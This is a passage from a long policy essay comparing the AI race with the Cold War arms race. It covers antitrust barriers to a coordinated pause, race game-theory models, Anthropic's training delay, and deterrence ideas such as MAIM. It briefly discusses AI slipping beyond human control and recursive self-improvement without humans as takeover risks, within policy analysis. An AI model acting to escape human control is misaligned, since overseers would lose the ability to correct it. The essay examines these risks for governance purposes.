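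Governments also have emergency powers over companies. Rehman suggests that in a war with China the United States could use the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make AI companies support the military, and he notes that Abraham Lincoln took over the telegraph network during the Civil War. These powers are better suited to making companies produce something than to making them stop.

Cold War missile engineers did not have to ask whether the government could stop a missile programme, but some of the people building AI want the government to have more power to stop them. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and for government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July more than 1,200 employees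 of frontier developers signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", asking Washington to help create international tools for slowing AI development if it began to move beyond human control.

### When agreeing to slow down may be illegal

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers. Two companies that agreed to limit their output would probably be breaking antitrust law. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts condemn an agreement between competitors merely to limit output without asking whether it did any good. They judge most other cooperation by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. Anthropic's June warning about self-improving AI raised the idea of a coordinated and verified pause, and *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*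 (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent one.

Companies accused of agreeing to slow down can face antitrust suits. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging the industry to cooperate on slowing down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly welcomed it the same day. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, and asked to represent all such subscribers in the country. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to progress more slowly than they would have under competition, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

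The plaintiffs object to what they call the "shortcut" of collective restraint (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*), but not to a company slowing down on its own, as Anthropic did when it later delayed training its next model. As evidence that the coordination began earlier, they cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That pressure is also why the plaintiffs' preferred alternative might not work, since a company that slows down alone expects to lose ground. The plaintiffs also have to prove that an agreement existed. Courts can infer one from conduct, but executives' public praise for an idea is weak evidence.

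Amodei anticipated the legal problem in his essay, writing that it would help if the government mediated, or at least enabled, safety discussions between the companies, and that this would take a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements, but replied that the companies did not need an antitrust exemption or new laws to start work. Miller takes a position closer to Altman's in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing legal routes leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

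Senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to a defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). But the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for an exemption as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), questioned the sincerity of companies that ask both for more regulation and for permission to agree limits among themselves (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

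In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published *AI & Antitrust* (2026), which asked a panel of antitrust experts whether an agreement between AI companies to slow down for safety needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another wanted the government to regulate frontier AI directly, arguing that developers had shown their incentives did not lead them to make it safe. At least one would accept an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination without one would start a slippery slope.

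One expert cited a 1978 Supreme Court case that raises a legal problem for a voluntary pause. The National Society of Professional Engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, and argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to accept safety as a justification for suppressing competition. AI companies can probably discuss tests and share warnings lawfully, but an agreement to hold back better models looks much riskier. A slowdown ordered by a government would be safer legally, because the companies would be obeying a law rather than making a deal. Cold War governments did not need legal permission of this kind to limit their own arsenals.

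### Contractors and armed services had their own interests

The state-run race was less centralised than the contrast with companies suggests. In the 1950s the US Army developed the Jupiter missile while the Air Force developed Thor, which had about the same range, and the government deployed both. Air Force intelligence also produced some of the highest forecasts of the Soviet long-range missile force. These fed the "missile gap" scare until satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of such missiles. In the late 1960s two Soviet design bureaus, under Mikhail Yangel and Vladimir Chelomei, fought so bitterly over the next missile that people in the industry called it the "little civil war". The leadership settled the dispute by building both designs.

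During the Cold War, a contractor could keep working on a weapon after a president cancelled its production. Jimmy Carter cancelled production of the B-1 bomber in 1977, but its maker, Rockwell, had spread the work across most of the states and kept working on the design with research money. Ronald Reagan revived the aircraft in 1981.

AI companies also benefit when the government fears a rival. *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, treats technology companies as power brokers in the American race with China. Liu summarizes the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In 2017, she writes, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales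 pitch. In 2024 a website funded by Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests would let China take the lead. OpenAI's submission to the White House on its AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times.

This resembles the Air Force's missile estimates, since the people describing the threat wanted money to counter it. But when the government said no to the B-1, Rockwell could only lobby, because it could not pay for a fleet of bombers itself. Anthropic kept training models after it lost its Pentagon business, because it had other customers.

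### How far governments steer the companies

The American government steers the AI race most directly through its control over chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips to hold back its military modernisation and surveillance (Bradford, Li and Waxman, 2025). The Trump administration later barred sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, but dropped the ban after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president (Phenomenal World, 2025). Smuggling also weakens the controls, with Malaysia and Singapore allegedly serving as grey markets, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

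Export controls can apply to AI models as well as chips. In June 2026 the US government shocked Europe by temporarily restricting exports of Anthropic's frontier models, according to an essay by Fried for the Hudson Institute. This shows that the government can quickly interrupt a company's sales abroad.

The American government's purchases give it less influence over AI companies than they gave it over Cold War weapons makers. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion. Those sums are large for Palantir but small beside what American companies spend on data centres. The AI Action Plan of 2025 is industrial policy in a looser sense than the Manhattan Project was. It promises faster approval for data centres, fewer regulations and more government buying, but lets the companies choose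 what to build.

Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues argue that the companies have also steered the government. Under President Biden, a group that included Anthropic, RAND and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt favoured keeping chips from China. Under President Trump, Nvidia and investors close to the White House favoured selling American technology as widely as possible. Policy changed as the second group's access replaced the first's. This suggests that companies influenced policy, but officials in both administrations had their own reasons for worrying about China, and companies that wanted opposite policies can't all have determined the outcome. Nvidia, for example, opposed the 2022 chip controls but failed to stop them. *Digital Disintegration* (2025) puts more weight on the state's resistance, attributing the split of the digital world into rival blocs to governments' efforts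 to confront the power of private AI firms.

### Chinese companies and their state

Private investors also own many of China's leading AI companies. Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund, and Zhipu AI raised about $2 billion from investors and a stock market listing. But the Chinese state can overrule an owner much faster than the US government can. After Jack Ma, the founder of the e-commerce company Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in 2020, the authorities stopped a $37 billion share offering by Alibaba's payments affiliate, Ant. A wider crackdown then cut the technology sector's value by about $2 trillion, according to Jacobin. Since 2023, companies have had to register public generative AI services with the internet regulator, which pays close attention to political content. Beijing has also told AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States, according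 to a Reuters report cited in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025).

The Chinese state has not used this power to run its own Manhattan Project. Liu notes that the country's main AI plan, AI+, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. She also finds no concerted effort to bring computing power under central control, which a state programme to build AGI would need. This evidence covers only published plans and visible actions, so it would have missed the secret Soviet bomb programme of the 1940s. Even so, a secret project large enough to build AGI would have to take chips from companies that are short of them, and those companies' customers would probably notice.

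If the two governments agreed on a limit, Beijing would face fewer legal obstacles than Washington in imposing it on its companies. Congress, the courts and the boards of several private companies could still undo what American negotiators had promised. The Chinese government could keep its promise more easily, but it would also be freer to break it quietly.

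## What changes when there are many competitors instead of two?

The Cold War race had two serious competitors. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, but none came near the leaders. In 1986, when the Soviet stockpile peaked, the world had more than 60,000 warheads. The United States and the Soviet Union owned over 98 per cent of them, while Britain, France and China together held fewer than 1,000.

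The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their arms race without much help from other countries. In 1963 they and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The treaty survived because neither country could overtake a superpower by testing more. In the missile talks of the 1980s, Moscow at first wanted to count British and French missiles on the American side, but it later dropped the demand without much risk to itself. In an AI race, a competitor that refuses to join an agreement matters far more if it is only a few months behind the leaders.

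### The field in late 2026

Much writing on AI assumes two competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, for example, treats the danger mainly as a contest between the United States and China. That is reasonable if each government would take charge of its companies in a crisis. Until that happens, the companies also race each other.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of knowledge, coding, science and office work into one index of what AI models can do. The table gives the best score for each of six developers. The American scores are from November, and the Chinese ones are from the launch of the index's current version on 27 October.

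| Developer | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| OpenAI (US) | GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| Google (US) | Gemini 4 Carbon | 60 |
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 46 |
| DeepSeek (China) | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32 |
| Zhipu AI (China) | GLM-5.3 | 32 |

The three American leaders are within five points of each other on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and the order changes often. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than OpenAI's previous best model and moved OpenAI past Google, according to *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). At the October launch, five companies, including Meta and Moonshot, each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests.

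How far behind the Chinese developers are depends on the measure. On the previous version of the index, the best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points. On the new one, which relies more on questions that developers can't see in advance, Kimi trailed by 12, and Moonshot had not yet published its weights. The best model with published weights trailed by 26. Spending on computing also affects scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 with the most computing allowed per task and 35 with the least, a bigger difference than the one between Moonshot and Anthropic in the table.

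Gaps measured in points can't be converted into months, but Anthropic's Dario Amodei describes the gaps in time. He says American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The passage appears in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

### A model of a race with many teams

The best-known argument that more competitors make an AI race more dangerous is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short game theory paper. It models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability c, with every value between 0 and a maximum μ equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins.

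Precautions therefore slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team receives 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The size of μ determines whether skill or recklessness decides the race, because dropping every precaution can add at most 1 to a team's score.

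The model's solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A developer could be in this position if it knows its budget and staff but not how hard the problem is. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it, so it gains εse/μ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases the extra risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and loss are equal, at s = μ/(en), or stay at full safety if that number is above 1. Below full safety, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

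Greater enmity between teams increases what each gains by cutting safety. Having more teams reduces what each has to lose by doing so, because a team with many rivals probably wasn't going to win anyway.

With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, two teams each choose a safety level of one half, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose one fifth, and the risk is 80 per cent. The rest of this table uses the paper's formulas for two other cases, in which teams know only their own capability or everyone's, again with μ = 1.

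| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In this table risk rises with the number of teams and with enmity, and ignorance is always safest. The reason is easiest to see in the bottom row. Suppose the best team leads the second by Δ and has chosen safety s. To overtake, the second team would have to lower its safety to just under s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff if it wins. If it stays behind, it can expect s(1 − e). Overtaking is therefore not worth it as long as s is at most Δ/e, and the leader can't choose a higher safety level without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a gap of 0.3 and maximum enmity, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3. With half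 the enmity, it can choose 0.6. Ignorance is safer because teams that don't know they are neck and neck can't react to it.

Extra teams make the race safer in one exceptional case, when skill matters much more than recklessness and each team knows only its own capability. The paper's summary slightly obscures this exception. With μ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others. If every team's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from about 10 to 22 per cent.

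AI developers in 2026 are closest to the public case, at least for their released models, which outsiders rank within days. In that case, only the gap between the top two teams matters. Adding competitors is dangerous because it tends to shrink that gap, which averages μ/(n + 1). Ten teams with one far ahead would be safer than two evenly matched teams, so the number of competitors alone is a poor guide to the danger.

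### What the model leaves out

All this assumes a single prize that goes to whoever is first. If AI is the endless commercial contest that some analysts describe, a team that comes second this year still has customers and can try again. The model also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. In reality, any of several developers could release something dangerous, so having more developers raises the risk even without a race. The model leaves out negotiation and regulation, though the paper suggests that merging teams or building trust would help.

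The model's most disputable assumption is that safety always slows a team down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can also reward safety. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is one executive's account of his own company's good influence, and he concedes that commercial pressure towards the bottom is "very real". Still, if engineers or customers prefer careful developers, some precautions add to a team's score. The model still describes fairly well the precautions that don't, such as holding back a finished AI system.

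### When the follower is the danger

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study a race between two states in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022). Each state's understanding of a risky technology improves over time, partly by luck, and a disaster harms both states. At every stage, each state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

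The paper finds that closely matched competitors are more dangerous only under some conditions, though Hatz's review summarises it as a warning about them. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak to have much chance, the follower waits, and the danger increases if it catches up. If they are very hostile and the follower is not far behind, it gambles on a version it barely understands. Catching up then makes everyone safer, because the follower can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

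This differs from *Racing to the Precipice*, where a smaller gap between the top two teams always makes the leader less careful. In that model, the second-place team never deploys anything. Here, the second-place state can deploy, and either state can wait for a safer version.

Chinese developers, some months behind and able to build strong AI models, look more like the capable follower than the hopeless one. If the two governments were hostile enough, export controls that kept China slightly behind could be worse than controls that kept it far behind, or than no controls. The paper warns against reading its results as advice to widen or close gaps. It favors having governments reduce the hostility, since more hostility never lowers the risk in its model.

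The other finding concerns safety research. Suppose that deploying a system carries a 10 per cent chance of disaster and both sides think this too high, so neither deploys it. If researchers cut the chance to 4 per cent and both sides then go ahead, the world is less safe even though the technology is safer. This effect, called risk compensation, applies when rivals are holding back their riskiest technology, as major militaries have mostly done with fully autonomous weapons. When rivals are deploying the technology anyway, safer versions reduce the danger. Companies already sell powerful chatbots, so safety work on those is more likely to reduce the danger than safety work that makes militaries more willing to deploy fully autonomous weapons.

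These results assume that a disaster is worse for each side than losing, that each can see how much the other knows, and that progress comes at a fixed rate regardless of spending. In the main version, a state that waits long enough also learns to use the technology with no risk at all. Relaxing that last assumption gave similar results. With three racers, a single leader was safest at low enmity and a three-way tie was safest at high enmity. The paper suggests that further competitors may add risk, because states would have less hope of being first to a safe version.

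### What one company's pause buys

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported Amodei's announcement on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage of a training run. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to better protect the model's parameters and improve its alignment. He called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

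The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the effect of a 42-day delay at Anthropic. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, about 6 per cent of its length, though the project thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, as does research at other developers.

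Both judgements can be right, because they concern different things. Six weeks is a large part of a few months' lead. In the terms of *Racing to the Precipice*, Anthropic is using some of its lead to take precautions, as a leader can. The world gets a better-guarded model from Anthropic and almost no extra time. One sceptical reader on the LessWrong forum wondered whether the company would have had a gap between runs anyway, and outsiders can't easily tell.

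Amodei also proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that the longer wait, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five. The 14-day version, if it stayed in force, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so their figures don't independently confirm Lifland's. Even a repeated wait would delay progress by months at most, because research would continue with the previous model, which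 is only slightly worse.

A Cold War government could lose less by stopping alone than an AI developer would. In August 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev halted Soviet nuclear tests and invited the United States to do the same. The United States kept testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987, still with tens of thousands of working warheads. If an AI developer stopped for eighteen months, its best model would probably fall behind those of several competitors, including Chinese ones.

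*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a petition by AI company employees, describes both companies and countries as under pressure not to slow down alone. One signatory added that a slowdown would work only if it were international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### Few companies, one chip supply chain

Coordination may be easier than the number of competitors suggests. The six developers in the index table form fifteen pairs of rivals, but only three of them are near the top, and two governments have authority over all six. In October, Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places. The three leading companies could agree on much if antitrust law allowed it.

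Larger groups of countries have sometimes agreed on restrictions. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships in fixed proportions, and the limits held for about fourteen years. In 1975, after India's nuclear test, seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on what they would sell and on what conditions. Only a few countries could supply the technology, though many wanted it.

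Advanced chips have even fewer suppliers. Cullen O'Keefe, one of the scholars Hatz reviewed, bases his "Chips for Peace" proposal on the likeness between chips and nuclear material. The name comes from Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Member states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and together withhold chips from countries that stayed out. A developer that wanted to break a limit would need a great many chips, and would have to get them from companies the members control.

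This is the strongest reason to think that many developers could be managed almost as if they were few. But the comparison with the London group breaks down because Moscow was a supplier and helped write the rules, while China is a customer. The main suppliers of advanced chips are in the United States and countries allied or friendly with it, and they are refusing to sell to China. The supply chain therefore gives Washington a way to slow China without China's consent. Hatz also notes that clubs of advanced states tend to entrench a global hierarchy, a complaint that countries without nuclear weapons have long made about the nuclear rules.

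Chip controls also do little about existing models, which a developer can keep improving with an older stock of chips. If the American companies stopped together, Chinese developers would catch up in roughly 6 to 12 months, by Amodei's estimate of the gap. Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slower development, so he wants Washington to pause AI research early and use the time to negotiate with Beijing. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, which leaves open what Beijing would get in return.

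## Is there an equivalent of second-strike deterrence against a rival's AI lead?

A country that falls behind in AI may take large risks to catch up or stop the leader unless it has reason to believe it will be safe anyway. During the Cold War, second-strike capability gave the side with fewer weapons such a reason.

### Why vulnerable weapons invite attack

Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND, a research organisation that worked mainly for the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that nuclear deterrence depends on how many of a country's weapons would still work after a surprise attack. Weapons that an enemy can destroy on the ground deter nobody, he argued. He thought that many Western politicians and strategists of the 1950s were badly mistaken in believing that two nuclear-armed enemies would deter each other automatically because any war would ruin both.

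A journalist had imagined a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles facing an America with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, and concluded that only a madman in Moscow would attack. Wohlstetter supposed that the ten bombers were at ten separate bases, in shelters that could withstand anything outside the bomb's own crater. Each would still have about one chance in a million of surviving, because the attacker could aim a thousand missiles at it. Buying more bombers would not solve the problem either. A squadron cost perhaps half a billion dollars over five years, and one missile costing $16 million could destroy it. Even allowing for missiles that failed or missed, the attacker would spend about one dollar for every ten the defender lost.

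Wohlstetter wrote that if both sides had forces like these, they would be like gunfighters in a Western. Each could hope to survive only by shooting first, so waiting would be the riskiest choice in a crisis. He distrusted the missiles the United States was about to station in Europe for the same reason. They would be too close to the Soviet Union to survive an attack but could easily be used to launch one, which made them a provocation.

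A force that could strike back had to be affordable and safe to keep for years, survive the attack, receive the order to fire, reach enemy territory, get past the defences and destroy targets that might have shelters. The United States met these requirements with weapons that were hard to find or hard to destroy. The first Polaris submarine went on patrol in November 1960 with 16 missiles, and by 1967 the navy had 41 such submarines. From 1962 the Air Force put Minuteman missiles in concrete silos, miles apart, so that one warhead could not destroy two. Wohlstetter had expected both weapons to help, but he warned that orders might not reach a submarine and that small missiles could carry few decoys. The Soviet Union sent comparable submarines to sea in the late 1960s.

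Once some weapons were sure to survive a first strike, a numerical lead gave little advantage, and even before then it gave less than one might expect. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had about 17 times as many long-range warheads as the Soviet Union. Robert McNamara later wrote that he and President Kennedy never considered using them first, because dozens of Soviet weapons would have survived to hit American cities. Historians still argue over whether the American lead helped make the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, back down.

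In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea as an extreme example of nuclear deterrence. The country has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Fearon likens a war between great powers before 1945 to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

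### Why an AI lead has no comparable ceiling

Extra warheads lose their value when the attacker runs out of targets worth hitting. Nobody can name a level of AI capability beyond which further improvement would be useless. A better model could write better software, design better drones and find flaws in defences that the previous model missed. The leader's advantage might also grow if AI speeds up its own development.

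A country that is behind in AI has no reliable way to strike back with it. A submarine that survives a first strike can retaliate without defeating the enemy's submarines, because its missiles only have to reach their targets, whereas a weaker AI system would have to get past a stronger one. If the lagging country threatened a cyberattack on the leader's power grid, for example, the leader could use its better AI to find and fix the vulnerabilities first. The threat would therefore weaken as the lead grew, just when the lagging country needed it most. It might not disappear, since an attacker needs only one vulnerability, but no government could rely on it as the Soviet Union relied on its submarines.

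The laggard could also steal the leader's model. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China very likely could steal an American model if it wanted to. Theft would shrink the lead for a while, but it would not punish the leader, and a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of the stolen model.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals. Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, define it as a lead against which even a nuclear-armed rival could not put up significant resistance, so an AI lead would be decisive against a nuclear power only if it could defeat that power's nuclear weapons. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates this from an overwhelming advantage, which would let the leader get its way with negligible harm to itself. With only a decisive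 advantage, the United States might be able to disempower China but decide that the risk to its own cities was too high.

### Could AI defeat a nuclear arsenal?

AI might help an attacker prevent a second strike at three of Wohlstetter's hurdles, by finding the weapons before they launch, cutting off the order to fire and shooting down the missiles. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman describes how software might detect a submarine from its wake or from slight temperature changes in the sea. Mobile missile launchers would also become easier to find and hit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also raises the fear of a missile defence that stops every missile.

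Fearon thinks fears that AI could make a disarming strike possible are exaggerated. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker must destroy submarines, bombers, mobile launchers and hidden stores at nearly the same time. Thousands of steps have to go right, and nobody can rehearse them. An AI system can learn chess from millions of games, but it has no past disarming strikes to learn from, so it could not reliably estimate the chance of success. Fearon also cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining readings from many sensors to find well-hidden weapons may be beyond any computer. AI also cannot predict a choice that a commander makes by tossing a coin.

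The defender can also make the attacker's job harder. A country that feared for its submarines at sea could keep some in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships can't follow. To protect its orders from hackers, it could disconnect its command systems from outside networks and use printed tables of random codes. Against better missile defences, it could add decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver warheads by other routes. Russia is already developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, partly in response to American missile defence.

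AI would also help the defender hide. Rehman expects underwater drones that imitate the signature of a missile submarine, and false images inserted into satellite feeds. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that copy the heat and radar signatures of real equipment to draw fire. Rehman concludes that any decisive lead in finding or hiding would probably be brief, and hard to measure while it lasted.

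The best reason to believe Fearon is that an attacker must find nearly every weapon, while the defender only has to leave the attacker unsure whether a few will survive. But his argument applies to states that have well-protected forces and time to adapt, and he accepts that AI could improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces. He also has no answer if AI could brainwash the officers who control the weapons, though he objects that if we assume AI has unlimited powers, there is nothing left to discuss.

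A government may act on the fear of a disarming strike even if the strike would fail. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that unjustified worries could still make states quick to strike in a crisis. Fearon agrees that this is more likely than a planned attack, and expects threatened states to build more weapons and control them in riskier ways. The gunfighters' problem could therefore return even if no AI system can find a submarine.

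Nuclear weapons also protect only some of what a country behind in AI might lose. Fearon thinks better AI could help a country seize marginal territory, as drones helped Azerbaijan take Nagorno-Karabakh, or give China an edge early in an attack on Taiwan. A government can't credibly threaten nuclear war over lost export markets or foreign propaganda. A nuclear arsenal would probably protect a country that lost the AI race from invasion, but would do little to stop the winner from growing richer and more influential at its expense.

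### Threatening the project itself

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) in 2025, doubt that nuclear deterrence would survive superintelligence. They expect a state with sole control of it to develop new weapons faster than anyone could answer them. If that state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would have reason to stop the project in either case, so they would threaten to sabotage it. A government that expected sabotage would not try to gain sole control.

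The sabotage would escalate in steps. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in training runs, then launch open cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and finally widen hostilities to targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest steps gives the target a chance to back down. Under the proposal, governments would also tell each other which projects they would not tolerate, and open those projects to some inspection.

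Deterrence against a rival's AI lead resembles mutual assured destruction in that each side stays open to a crippling response, so neither tries for total victory. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) concede that the two arrangements otherwise differ a good deal.

| | Mutual assured destruction | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A nuclear attack | A project close to sole control of superintelligence |
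| Timing of the response | After the rival has attacked | Before the rival finishes |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its cities | Its AI projects |
| Need to know who attacked | Yes | No, according to Hendrycks and Khoja |
| Intended duration | Indefinite | Some years, until states can check on each other |

MAIM thus reverses Wohlstetter's advice that each side protect what its rival would most like to destroy, because it works only if the AI project stays easy to destroy. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a Cold War precedent for agreeing to stay exposed. It kept the United States and the Soviet Union from defending most of their cities, but they did not agree to leave their missiles exposed.

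*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that security at AI companies would also need to keep models away from terrorists and criminals while letting rival governments watch the work and interfere with it. Delaney writes that an American supporter of MAIM might therefore favour stopping short of the highest grade of cybersecurity and putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people. Companies would find either choice hard to explain to their customers.

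Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. This is a better parallel than mutual assured destruction, but a less reassuring one. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and in June 2025 it began strikes on Iran that the United States joined nine days later. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons. American officials discussed attacking China's nuclear sites before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials considered it in 1969, but neither government went ahead. After the 1981 strike, Iraq moved to a larger, secret programme.

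### Red lines, hidden computers and the risk of war

A nuclear attack is a single, unmistakable event, whereas AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney call this a salami-slicing problem, because a country could approach superintelligence without any one step justifying an attack. Hendrycks would draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design their successors without human help. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to stop the development of AI smarter than humans, considers this far too late. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that some people expect the recursion to happen too fast for a rival to notice and respond. It also argues that a model good at programming is already good at AI research, so a government can't forbid one and allow the other.

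Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give rivals months or years, and that a deterrent doesn't need a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a severe enough cyberattack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how severe, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. But few governments have much to gain from blacking out America in peacetime, while AI companies have a great deal to gain from automating research, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves say most leading ones plan to do it. A vague threat is less likely to stop something people badly want to do.

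A rival also has to notice when a company crosses the line, and to judge correctly how dangerous the project is. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), suggests that the threat of sabotage could persuade states to accept inspectors. MIRI finds this circular, since a government needs the inspectors' information before it can make a precise threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already spy on AI developers, and that poor visibility would be a problem in any race to superintelligence. That is true, but a government with poor visibility is more likely to attack by mistake if it has promised to attack.

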